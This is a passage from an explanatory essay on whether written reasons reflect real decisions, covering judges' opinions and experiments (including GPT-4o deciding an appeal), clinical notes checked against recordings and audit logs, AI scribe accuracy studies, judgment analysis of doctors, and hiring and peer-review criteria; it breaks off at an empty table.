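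Even in this case, some of the record was missing. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically, and the associations asked McMahon to penalize the government for the lost messages. She refused because the associations had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone meant to keep evidence from them. She accepted that the messages might well have supported their case. If the officials had done more of their planning on Signal and less in emails and spreadsheets, the court would have had little besides the letters.

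## Does a judge's written opinion give the judge's actual reasons?

Judges rarely face the tests they apply to everyone else. A judge can order a cabinet secretary's department to hand over its emails and can refuse to believe a prosecutor, but nobody may ask the judge under oath how she reached her decision. On appeal, the higher court considers whether the law and the evidence support the result, not whether the reasons in the opinion led the judge to it.

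This exemption has practical grounds. If losing parties could question judges, many lawsuits would lead to a second lawsuit about the first, and a judge might start to favour whichever side seemed likelier to make trouble. An appeal court can also work out most legal questions for itself, so it can correct a wrong answer without knowing why the judge gave it. It can't correct a firm's choice of accountant in the same way, because the law leaves that choice to the firm.

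Courts avoid deciding whether a judge's stated reasons are the actual ones, even when they have good grounds for suspicion. In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), a coal executive spent about $3 million to help elect a judge to West Virginia's highest court. The judge then joined a 3–2 majority that threw out a $50 million verdict against the executive's company. He said he had searched his own motives and found no bias. The U.S. Supreme Court did not dispute this, but it held that he should have stepped aside because the risk of bias was too high.

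### The hunch and the opinion

In the 1920s and 1930s, American lawyers known as the legal realists argued that legal rules explain far less about decisions than opinions suggest. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that he studied the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch. He set out the logical argument afterwards, in the opinion. Jerome Frank, who later became a judge, argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges, like other people, usually start from a conclusion and look for premises to support it. But Frank added that a judge who finds no acceptable premises will normally drop the conclusion and try another. On his account, the need for legal reasons can limit which results a judge reaches, even if those reasons did not suggest the result.

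When the federal appeals judge Richard Posner retired in 2017, he described his method in an interview that *Motivated Reasoning in the Field* quotes. He said that he first looked for "a sensible resolution of this dispute" and only then checked whether a precedent or some other legal obstacle stood in the way. He found such precedents "often extremely easy to get around".

The usual reply to the realists is that the origin of a decision doesn't matter, because the opinion is a public justification that commits the courts. Suppose a judge dislikes a landlord and rules for the tenant on the ground that a clause in the lease is void. Later courts have to follow the published reason, not the unwritten dislike, so the next landlord with that clause should lose too, even if he is charming.

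The reply that published reasons commit judges in later cases works better for law than for facts. If a judge rules against a landlord on the ground that his testimony isn't credible, that finding doesn't bind anyone in the next case. The reply also assumes that judges take published reasons seriously. In *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987), the legal scholar David Shapiro argued that statutes and precedents can't restrain judges who feel free to believe one thing about them and write another.

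### The same appeal with two different generals

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, tested the realist claim on 32 US federal judges, who spent 55 minutes on an appeal from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an allied army in Bosnia, knowing that its soldiers were killing civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting. Both sides agreed that he had not directed his help specifically at the crimes, and the only legal question was whether the offence required him to have done so.

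The researchers varied the precedent and the general. The precedent, from the same tribunal, either required "specific direction" or rejected that requirement. Both versions were weak, because a judge could fairly call the relevant passage a side remark or say that the facts were different. Some judges read about Horvat, a Croat general who regretted the bloodshed and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about Vuković, a Serb general who had told the court he was sorry only that the war had not killed more of Serbia's enemies. Neither man's attitude was relevant to the legal question.

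The researchers' *Online Appendix* (2026) lists every decision, and these are the numbers of judges who upheld the conviction:

| | Precedent favours acquittal | Precedent favours conviction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Vuković | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 |
| Total | 9 of 14 | 11 of 18 | 20 of 32 |

The general's character made a difference of about 45 percentage points, and the precedent made no detectable difference. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. Three judges seem to have entered the wrong verdict by mistake, since they gave reasons for the opposite one, but the difference due to his character is still about 40 points after correcting those entries.

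The written reasons are almost entirely about law, evidence and policy. Twenty judges discussed the precedent, and half followed it while half explained it away. Of the six who discussed a precedent that favoured Vuković, five set it aside, for instance as a quotation out of context. Of the six who discussed a precedent that hurt Horvat, three set it aside, and one of those three said there was enough disagreement to treat the question as open. Only one judge mentioned Horvat's remorse, but dismissed it and upheld his conviction.

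As with the struck jurors, the gap shows that something influenced the group but not which judges it influenced. The sympathy effect may also depend on the case, since a gloating war criminal presumably arouses stronger feelings than a careless driver. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law mattered. The finding that precedent has little effect has held up better. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, tested 299 judges from seven countries on an international criminal appeal and found no effect of precedent, even though one version of the precedent strongly favoured the defendant.

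Opinions can leave out respectable influences too. Chinese judges may not cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, and in surveys most have said that precedent plays little or no role. Yet when Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) gave Chinese judges a case to decide, precedent seemed to influence them significantly. The judges typically read the earlier cases before the statutes but rarely mentioned those cases. What judges put in an opinion seems to depend heavily on what the rules allow them to cite.

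### A language model hears the appeal

Eric Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave a nearly identical appeal to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but the general's character did not, the reverse of the result with judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, had found the same pattern as GPT-4o's among 91 American law students.

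Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge, for instance by telling it to consider sympathy. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the chatbot Claude drafted and they edited, the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Posner and Saran suspect that experienced judges depart from the rules because they know when a rule would produce an unjust result. That may be so, but then it is odd that none of the judges defended leniency towards a remorseful general in writing.

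On these two factors, a legalistic opinion described GPT-4o's decisions better than it described the judges'. This does not show that GPT-4o's explanations are faithful, because the experiment could detect only the influence of factors the researchers varied. Posner made a similar point about AI judges in an April 2026 lecture, where he said it was "not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

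### Does writing reasons improve the decision?

American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify the ruling they first chose, failed and changed their minds. If this happens often, the duty to give reasons improves decisions even when the finished opinion leaves out some of the judge's reasons.

*Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016) tested the idea on 145 judges from Zhejiang province in China. In the case they read, three men robbed a woman in her car and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them to get her money back and hit the motorcycle, and one of the men died. The judges had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence or manslaughter. Some of them also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day, which was a matter for a separate trial.

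The bribe raised the average sentence from 0.74 to 2.04 years among judges who decided immediately, but only from 0.62 to 0.96 years among judges who had to write their reasons first. Writing also made judges less confident (64% on average, against 72%). However, the groups were small, and the reduction in the bribe's effect was only marginally significant. A compulsory one-minute pause worked about as well, so the benefit may come from stopping to think.

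Liu also checked whether writing made judges ignore everything about a defendant. In a theft case, he told some of them that the thief had a recent conviction, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. The conviction added about a year to the sentence whether or not the judges wrote first.

The order of writing and deciding also matters. In another of Liu's experiments, all the judges wrote reasons, some before deciding and others afterwards. In the case they were given, a poor motorcyclist rushing his pregnant wife to hospital had injured a man, and the law required him to pay more than he could easily afford. Judges who wrote first awarded the victim 183,490 yuan on average, while those who decided first awarded 138,402. Liu points out that Spamann and Klöhn's judges wrote their reasons after reaching a verdict, so the American experiment may have missed any benefit of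 writing reasons.

The awards in the motorcycle case were closer to the law, though some people would call them less fair. Katz and Zamir (2025) studied this tension in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*. According to Bar-Ilan University's summary, judges who provide written justifications tend to rely more on formal legal rules and less on their sense of what is fair in the particular case. This shift may or may not be an improvement, depending on the rule.

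Research on accountability helps to explain why the order matters. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before making up their minds, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. If they learn this after committing themselves, they defend what they decided. Psych Safety's *Accountability* describes a 1983 study in which people who had to answer to someone they knew was liberal or conservative moved towards that person's position, without thinking in a more complex way.

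A trial judge often knows roughly what the appeal court thinks, so she may write her opinion to please it. A judge who announces her ruling in court and writes the opinion three weeks later has already committed herself, and she will probably spend those weeks looking for support for the ruling.

### Dissents, appeals and statistics

Dissenting judges have read the same briefs as the majority and have usually discussed the case with them in private. They can point out a precedent the majority ignored or a fact it left out. But they can seldom prove why their colleagues ruled as they did, and when a judge sits alone there is no one to dissent.

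An appeal can correct a mistake of law or a finding that the evidence doesn't support. It is much less useful against a biased decision that falls within the range of acceptable results. In Spamann and Klöhn's case, a competent lawyer could have written a respectable opinion for either side, and a higher court would have had no reason to suspect that the general's character had mattered.

Outcome statistics can reveal influences that judges leave out of their opinions. Many courts assign cases more or less at random, so over many cases each judge should get a similar mix, and any remaining difference in results probably comes from the judges. Cai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Judges Exhibit Gender Bias?*, used this method on almost all divorce cases in China. They found that the grant rate for women's petitions, relative to men's, was 1.2 percentage points higher with female judges than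 with male judges, mainly because female judges treated male plaintiffs more harshly. A judge is unlikely to admit this in an opinion, and nobody could find it by reading opinions one at a time. But an average gap of 1.2 points is almost no help in explaining the decision in any particular divorce.

According to *The Pervasive Influence of Ideology at the Federal Circuit Courts*, judges' political affiliations help to predict outcomes in over 90% of US federal appeals. This means that affiliation shifts the odds in nearly every kind of case, not that it decides nine cases in ten. A difference between Democratic and Republican judges also can't show which of them is departing from the law, or whether either is rationalizing, because they may sincerely read the same statute differently.

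### Opinions drafted by AI

Many judges have a law clerk write the first draft of an opinion, so the clerk is the one who finds out whether the decision can be justified in writing. The published version of *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018) added an experiment in which judges delegated the writing of reasons, and delegating reinforced their biases.

At a court in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, the judge makes an initial decision, a language model generates reasoning for it, and the judge revises the text (Liu and Li, 2024, *How do judges use large language models?*). Liu and Li worried that this would entrench whatever the judge already believed, but their experiment with real judges gave mixed results. Regardless of how the procedure affects the judge, it makes the opinion poor evidence of how she decided, because the model was given the result and could have generated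 reasoning for the opposite decision. A human clerk can also write reasons to fit a result, but a clerk who finds the argument weak may tell the judge.

American courts have so far worried more about invented citations. In October 2025, two federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, admitted that their staff had used AI on error-ridden orders. Reuters (2025) reports that the orders went out without the usual review. A New York state senator has proposed banning fabricated legal authority from judges' writings, according to the Post-Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026). Such a ban would not cover an opinion that cites real cases to support a decision the judge made for other reasons.

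*What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes guidelines that Quebec's courts adopted after a ruling there cited cases that did not exist. Judges may use AI to correct or translate text they have already written, but not to analyse evidence, decide a case or draft the reasons. A judge who follows the guidelines still has to find out for herself whether she can justify her decision in writing. It will be hard to catch a judge who breaks them unless the draft cites a nonexistent case.

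## How can a clinical note be checked against what the clinician did and weighed?

A doctor who writes up a consultation is explaining her own decision, as a judge does in an opinion. But her note also reports things that someone else in the room could have seen, such as whether she listened to the patient's chest, and a researcher can check those against a recording. It is harder to find out whether what she heard led her to the diagnosis.

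A typical note sets out what the patient complained of, what the doctor found, what she thinks is wrong and what she plans to do. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) says in *Importance of Documentation* that good notes protect the government's payment programmes, patients and doctors.

Each of these uses tempts doctors to tidy the note. Colleagues who take over the patient want a clear story, so a doctor may leave out a diagnosis she considered for ten minutes and dropped. Insurers pay according to what the note contains. In 1995 the agency that runs Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, tied payment to documentation, which gave doctors a reason to list more questions and examinations. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may record the warning she always gives, even if she doesn't remember giving it this time. PSNet's *Questionable hospital chart documentation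 practices by physicians* (2011) summarizes a 2008 survey in which more than half of the physicians had engaged in questionable practices, such as recording information they had not obtained themselves or writing notes on patients they had not seen.

### Did the examination happen?

The most direct way to check a clinical note is to observe doctors at work. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, did this in two American emergency departments with nine licensed doctors still training as specialists. The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time. Observers watched 180 encounters, ticked off each part of the physical examination on a checklist, and recorded the conversation. The researchers then compared the recordings and checklists with the notes.

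The researchers looked at two parts of each note. The "review of systems" lists the symptoms the doctor asked about, grouped into 14 body systems. Doctors typically documented all 14, while the recordings typically confirmed five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the documented systems. For the physical examination, the researchers counted only entries that implied a visible act. "Lungs clear to auscultation" counted because it implies that the doctor used a stethoscope, but "respirations unlabored" did not. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the body systems with such entries.

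The lower figure depends partly on how the researchers interpreted a stock phrase. In 97 of 177 notes, the doctor wrote that all other systems were negative, or something equivalent, and the researchers took this as a claim to have asked about all 14 groups. When they counted only the groups that doctors listed individually, the share confirmed rose to 54.2%.

When patients came in with abdominal or urinary complaints, only 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region lacked support, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The doctors mostly did the examinations that mattered for the complaint and padded the notes with others. That looks more like a response to billing rules and pre-filled text than an attempt to cover up careless diagnosis. Most of the false entries were also probably not reasons for the doctors' decisions.

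The study covered only nine doctors, all from one training programme. Three others withdrew their data, citing privacy, when they learned the study's real purpose. Most observers were undergraduates, who may have missed examinations that only a doctor would notice, although pairs of observers agreed 96.8% of the time. Supervising doctors could also edit the notes, and the observers, who followed the trainees, would not have seen a supervisor examine a patient alone. Some of the unsupported entries may therefore be true, but it is hard to believe that this accounts for nearly half of them.

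To keep doctors from behaving differently under observation, Weiner, Wang and colleagues sent actors with hidden recorders to 36 physicians, who did not know which patients were actors (*How accurate is the medical record?*, 2020). They compared 105 notes with the recordings and found 636 errors. Doctors had left out 455 findings and charted 181 they never made, and 90% of the notes contained at least one error.

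The errors also affected the bills. In 21 cases the note supported a higher charge than the recording did, and in four cases a lower one. Forgetfulness alone should not produce errors that favour the doctor so consistently. The notes supported billing 40 visits at level 4, the second-highest level, while the recordings supported 23.

Money cannot explain every inaccurate note, though. A different Weiner led *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, 2024), a study of 49 visits at clinics for US military veterans. Close to half of the notes contained information that reviewers expected to find in the visit transcript but could not. The researchers suspected templates, which insert ready-made text such as normal examination findings. A doctor who forgets to delete a line then records an examination she didn't do. But a transcript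 can't show an examination done in silence, so the study probably overstates the problem.

Notes also reflect what the doctor thought mattered. In the veterans' study, 92% of notes fully covered psychological or social issues when doctors raised them, compared with 45% when patients did. Someone who reads only the note may think that a patient never mentioned a problem such as losing his job.

It is risky to assume that if a doctor didn't write something down, she didn't do it. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* reviews one comparison of notes with audio recordings, in which the notes recorded 31% of the occasions when doctors advised patients about smoking and 29% of those when they advised about alcohol. The notes almost never recorded such advice when doctors hadn't given it. Whether notes overstate or understate what the doctor did seems to depend on the item, and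 perhaps on whether a template or a fee prompts the doctor to enter it.

The person who writes a hospital note may not be the one who made the decision. On an Australian surgical ward round, a senior surgeon talks and a junior doctor takes notes. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025) filmed 135 of these bedside discussions for *Lost in transcription* and found that the notes recorded 67.6% of the major points correctly, got 4.1% wrong and omitted 28.3%. One surgeon wanted a urinary drain removed because of the infection risk, but the junior doctor wrote that it should stay in. One patient said she still felt nauseous, but her note read "denies nausea or vomiting". Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% between junior doctors. In a dispute, an error in the note could make the surgeon's true account look like a later invention.

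### What an audit log can show

Very few clinics film their consultations, but nearly all electronic record systems keep an audit log, an automatic record of who opened a patient's record, when, from which computer, and whether they viewed, added, changed or deleted anything. American privacy rules have required hospitals to record this activity since 2005, mainly to catch staff who look up patients without good reason. Many systems also keep earlier versions of a note.

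Suppose a doctor sends a woman with chest pain home on March 1 and she dies of a heart attack on March 3. The log shows that he signed his note at 4:10 p.m. on March 1 and reopened it on March 5, an hour after the hospital told him of her death. He then added a sentence saying he had told her to come back at once if the pain returned. He may have given the warning and later noticed that he hadn't written it down. But he wrote the sentence four days after the visit, and without the log a reader would assume he wrote it that day.

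The accepted way to make a late entry is to add it under its real date, say why it is late and leave the original text alone, much as auditors must. If a patient obtained a copy of a note before it was improperly changed, her lawyer can compare the two versions. In paper charts, the ink may differ, or the form may have been printed after the supposed date of the entry. With electronic records, the lawyer asks for the log. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a New York appeal court ordered a hospital to hand over the log covering a patient's care after an operation, because it could show what care he had received. An undisclosed change can ruin a defence even if the treatment was sound, because jurors may stop believing the rest of the notes.

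A log records only what people did to the file, so it can't confirm what they did to the patient. It can show that a doctor had a scan report open for four seconds, but not whether she understood it. A doctor in Berdahl's study inserted a template of normal findings while the patient was still in the room, and a log would have given no reason to suspect the doctor. Late writing is also often innocent, since the veterans' clinics allowed doctors 24 hours to finish their notes.

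### Notes drafted by AI

Many clinics now use AI scribes, which record the consultation and draft a note for the clinician to edit and sign. If the clinic keeps the recording, anyone who doubts the note can check it against the recording, a comparison that used to require a research project. But the software also makes errors.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribe products. Most were recordings or transcripts made for research, many with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% contained at least one error confirmed by a strict review. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in telephone consultations. In one of these consultations, the doctor says she would normally examine the patient at this point but can't, yet the note lists the patient's own description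 of the rash under "physical examination", as if the doctor had observed it.

Other errors concerned the doctor's reasoning. One product repeatedly left out the working diagnosis. In one consultation, the doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave the resulting advice without the diagnosis. In another, the doctor proposed a thumb splint and immediately corrected this to a wrist brace, but two products recorded the splint as the treatment given, so a later reader would look for a reason for a treatment she had not chosen.

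The 31.3% depends heavily on how strictly errors are counted. The researchers used AI models to find possible errors, then told two other AI models to reject any finding they could defensibly reject. On a sample of 115 notes, this procedure flagged 27.8%. One of the same models flagged 96.5% when told to apply the standard of an informal read before signing. Two clinicians checked separate samples of the findings that survived the strict review and upheld 20 of 21 and 12 of 12. But they also accepted all 13 rejected findings that the researchers had mixed in, so either the strict count is too low or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker flags.

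The scribes also had no access to patient records, which would have supplied the names and dates they sometimes invented. Without those two kinds of error, the rate falls to 24.8%. The notes were also drafts, which a clinician is supposed to correct.

It is less clear how well clinicians correct AI drafts. In a 2024 pilot at a Californian health system, physicians checked 356 of their own AI drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 18% of the drafts left out something the physician would have included and 11.5% contained invented information. In 5.3% of drafts, the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Among 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing data, physicians had changed nothing in 14.9%. Some of those notes presumably needed no changes, since physicians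 reported no problems in about two-thirds of the drafts they checked. But they were checking from memory, usually a few hours after the visit, so they would not notice if a draft left out something they had forgotten.

UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Raters who did not know who had written each note scored the human notes higher in every case. NEJM Clinician mentions that some recordings had accented speech or background noise, and that in one visit both people wore masks. The largest gap that epocrates reports, 43.8 out of 50 for human notes against 20.3 for AI notes, came from the noisy recording. However, these clinicians wrote notes from a recording as a separate task, while Berdahl's doctors wrote theirs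 during emergency department shifts, under billing pressure. The comparison therefore does not show that AI drafts are less accurate than the notes doctors ordinarily write.

In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, 30 clinicians at another Californian health system said they edited drafts to correct mistakes, but also to reduce their legal risk and meet billing rules. Legal and billing concerns can therefore still distort a note when a clinician edits an AI draft. A clinic that kept the recording, the draft and the signed note could see what the clinician changed, though not always why.

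Some vendors and hospitals want to use a second AI model to check notes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the audit of three scribes, found that such models did little better than chance at detecting what a note had left out. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but not well enough to solve the problem.

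### Measuring how much each finding counted

Even a perfect recording would show only that the doctor looked at a patient's throat, and not whether what she saw there decided the prescription. To investigate that, researchers use judgment analysis, as Morris and colleagues did with choices of homes and films. With doctors, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a few factors that might affect the decision and writes a set of cases in which they vary.
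2. The doctor judges every case, for instance by rating how likely she would be to prescribe a drug.
3. A regression, which is a formula fitted to her ratings, estimates how far each factor raised or lowered them.
4. The researcher converts these effects into shares of 100%.
5. The doctor divides 100 points among the factors according to how much she thinks each one influenced her, and the researcher compares the two sets of weights.

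Take an invented doctor who decides whether to give antibiotics for a sore throat. The three factors are fever, pus on the tonsils, and whether the patient asks for antibiotics. Each is either present or absent, which makes eight possible patients. The doctor rates her likelihood of prescribing for each from 0 to 100, and this formula fits her ratings:

rating = 10 + 16 × fever + 24 × pus + 40 × request

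Each factor counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A patient with a fever and pus who doesn't ask for antibiotics gets 10 + 16 + 24 = 50. Because the eight patients cover every combination of factors, a reader can check the weights by hand. Her ratings average 70 for the four patients who ask and 30 for the four who don't, a difference of 40.

The three effects add up to 80, so fever accounts for 16/80, or 20%, of the total. The doctor, however, believes that she mostly goes by the fever:

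| Factor | Weight she states | Weight in her ratings | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 50% | 20% | −30 |
| Pus on the tonsils | 40% | 30% | −10 |
| Patient's request | 10% | 50% | +40 |

Her notes might read "fever, pus on tonsils, antibiotics given", and every word could be true. The analysis shows that across these cases the patient's request mattered more than either finding, though she may not know this.

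When factors have different units, such as degrees and years, the raw effects are not comparable. Yang and Thompson (2016), in *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, used correlations instead. The weight of factor i is

wᵢ = |rᵢ| / (|r₁| + |r₂| + … + |rₖ|),

where rᵢ is the correlation between that factor and the person's judgments, and k is the number of factors. For the sore-throat doctor this gives the same 20%, 30% and 50%.

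*Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, a 2018 study by Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues, shows how much doctors can differ. The researchers sent 28 Irish general practitioners a booklet with 34 versions of "James", a 45-year-old factory worker with chronic back pain. The versions differed in his mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and current pain. For each version, the doctors rated how serious his condition was and how likely he was to become disabled.

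Fourteen doctors gave most weight to pain when judging how serious the condition was, and ten gave most weight to mobility. One doctor's ratings depended almost entirely on pain (98%), and another's on mobility (90%). None gave most weight to motivation when judging seriousness, but 11 did when judging the risk of future disability. The researchers also calculated R², the share of the variation in a doctor's ratings that the formula reproduces. The median was 0.80 for seriousness and 0.74 for future disability. A low R² would make the weights less trustworthy, because it would mean the doctor was inconsistent or was using something the formula left out.

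### What doctors know about their own prescribing

Dwyer and colleagues compared doctors with one another, but not with their own accounts. In the 1990s, the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Clare Harries and their colleagues had compared British general practitioners' decisions with the doctors' own accounts of them. The doctors decided whether they would prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs to a long series of invented patients, and said how much each factor influenced their decisions.

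The doctors' prescribing generally depended on fewer factors than they said it did. They usually said a factor was relevant if it clearly affected their decisions, but they also called many factors relevant that had no detectable effect. They seem to have partly described what a careful doctor ought to consider, which would mean they mixed reasons that could justify a decision with the reasons that led to it.

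Other explanations are more charitable. A regression on a limited number of cases can miss a factor with a small effect. A doctor may also check every patient for something, such as liver disease, that changes her decision in only a few. She would be right to say that she considers it, but the regression would give it almost no weight. Standard regression also does not account for the shortcuts that Morris and colleagues found.

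If the pattern is general, a doctor's list of reasons is more likely to be too long than too short. But doctors had little to be ashamed of in these cases. They may be less willing to say that a patient's race, or a wish to get a difficult patient out of the room, influenced a decision.

### Where judgment analysis can mislead

Real patients' symptoms tend to occur together. If nearly everyone with pus on the tonsils also has a fever, the regression can't separate their effects on the doctor's decision, and small changes in the data can shift the weight from one to the other. Researchers therefore prefer invented cases, in which they can vary the factors independently. Brehaut, Poses and colleagues (2007), in *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, planned to vary eight factors independently across 16 cases, including some, such as occupation,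 that should not affect the treatment. But Dwyer and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least five cases per factor, which would require 40 cases for eight factors. Sixteen may be enough to find a tendency among hundreds of doctors, but that is few for judging an individual doctor.

People can also decide differently in invented cases than in real ones. Dwyer's doctors saw James's pain as a bar on a chart, which is easier to ignore than a man wincing as he sits down. A patient's request for antibiotics probably also influences doctors less on paper, since no one is waiting for an answer.

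Yang and Thompson tested the effect of realism by giving 34 experienced nurses and 63 student nurses the same 25 cases twice, first on paper and then with a computerized dummy and a bedside monitor. The nurses judged whether each patient was at risk of sudden deterioration. Across the whole group, the weight given to each sign hardly changed, with breathing rate going from 0.275 to 0.280. But the experienced nurses gave breathing rate substantially more weight with the dummy than on paper, while the students did not. Practice may have contributed, since everyone did the paper cases first. Even so, paper cases may be least reliable for experienced staff.

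The stated weights can also be ambiguous. A doctor who says fever is very important may mean that it is important in medicine or would matter if it were extreme. If all the patients in the booklet have temperatures between 37.5 and 38 degrees, fever will barely affect her ratings, and she will seem to lack insight even though she was only answering a different question.

Like the statistical studies of jury selection, the method misses any factor that nobody recorded, and it can't show the reason for an individual decision.

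### When the diagnosis comes first

Besides weighing the findings, the doctor decides what they are, and she may already have a diagnosis in mind when she does. Studies from the 1970s found that physicians form their first ideas about a diagnosis within seconds of meeting the patient.

In psychology, "predecisional information distortion" is the tendency to read new information as favouring whichever option is already ahead. Measuring it without affecting it is difficult. Researchers usually ask doctors to rate each new piece of information as it arrives. In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016) investigated whether the rating scales alter the distortion.

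Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, ran three online experiments with British family doctors to study what follows a first diagnosis. In the first experiment, 194 doctors read short descriptions of two patients, one with chest pain and one with breathlessness, then diagnosed each and rated their certainty from 0 to 10. They then received further information that fitted both the obvious diagnosis and others. Doctors changed their diagnosis 48% of the time, and each extra point of initial certainty reduced the odds of a change by about 20%. Across the experiments, doctors who were confident at the start looked for less information and interpreted it in a more biased way.

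The researchers did not control how confident each doctor was, so confidence may not have caused the bias. Some doctors may be both more confident and less thorough. The researchers had hoped a list of possible diagnoses would make doctors more open-minded, but it had no clear and consistent effect. They suggest the list may even backfire if a doctor sees her own diagnosis on it and takes that as support.

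Doctors may also settle on a diagnosis too early. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some with an eye-catching but misleading detail at the beginning or the end. They timed the students because one who settles on the wrong diagnosis too soon should finish faster, while one who is torn between two diagnoses should take longer. Their title indicates that they favour settling too soon as the explanation.

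An early diagnosis also makes it harder to apply judgment analysis to real notes, because it can shape the findings a doctor records. Suppose two doctors hear the same faint crackle in a patient's lung. One suspects pneumonia, writes "crackles at right base" and prescribes antibiotics. The other suspects anxiety, writes "chest clear" and prescribes nothing. Over hundreds of such notes, a regression would show that crackles strongly predicted antibiotics. Both doctors would seem to have followed their findings closely, even though their diagnoses had shaped those findings. Invented cases avoid this problem because the researcher supplies the findings, but they also leave out the step where the bias enters, when the doctor decides what to record.

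An audit log can show that a doctor entered her findings before her diagnosis, but not that she thought of them in that order. A better check is for a second clinician to examine the patient without knowing what the first one concluded. This is rarely practical once a case is in dispute, because the patient has usually recovered or died, and anyone who reviews the file instead will probably know the outcome.

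## Do criteria fixed in advance keep reviewers and authors from reasoning backwards?

Most decisions leave people some freedom over which criteria count. A manager hiring an accountant can value experience, exam results or an easy manner with clients. If he already likes one applicant, he can reason backwards from the choice to the criteria, deciding that the job needs whatever that applicant has. An employer can make this harder by having him rank the criteria before he sees any applications.

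Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested this in *Constructed Criteria* (2005) with an imaginary vacancy for a police chief. Participants read about applicants who were either streetwise but short of formal education, or well educated but short of street experience. They did not think that the men and women had different strengths, but they tended to say that the job required whatever credentials the man had. In a further experiment, participants who committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender did not discriminate.

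These experiments were small, and the main result did not replicate. Uhlmann and a larger group of researchers repeated the police-chief study for a paper published in 2020. This time male evaluators slightly preferred the woman, female evaluators had no consistent preference, and neither group shifted the criteria to favour men. Participants who thought themselves especially objective favoured criteria that suited the woman, the reverse of the original finding. Of the 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 had expected male evaluators to prefer the man. Attitudes may have changed in the 15 years between the two papers. Some participants may also have guessed the study's purpose, because those who had taken part in similar research favoured women more. The new study did not repeat the experiment in which people committed to criteria first, so there is little evidence that doing so helps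 in hiring.

People can bend criteria in either direction, though. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) ran six studies of hiring and college admissions, in some of which people favoured their own group and in others a different one. In one study, men chose between a man and a woman for a job at a construction company, where one applicant had more education and the other more experience. They tended to prefer the man whichever advantage he had, and to rate that advantage as more important. Norton and colleagues call this casuistry, and argue that it lets people seem unbiased to themselves as well as to others. A participant who praises the man's education may sincerely value education, but would have found experience just as persuasive if the man had more of that instead.

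### The same paper with different results

Scientific journals ask specialists to judge whether a paper deserves publication. Reviewers are supposed to judge a study's methods regardless of its results, but the criteria for a good method leave them a lot of discretion.

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent versions of a fake paper to 75 reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology. Behaviourists used rewards to shape behaviour, and their critics had begun to argue that rewarding children makes them lose interest once the rewards stop. The paper described an experiment in which preschool children won toys for solving puzzles. Every reviewer read the same introduction and methods, but the results differed. In one version, the rewarded children were the most active group after the rewards ended. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels on the graph so that they were the least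 active. Other reviewers saw no results, or ambiguous results with a discussion that interpreted them one way or the other.

The paper also contained a typing error that Mahoney had overlooked. It said that the researchers had divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. The table gives the average ratings from the 67 reviewers who replied, on a scale from 0 to 6, and the share who noticed the error:

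| Results in the paper | Methods | Recommendation | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
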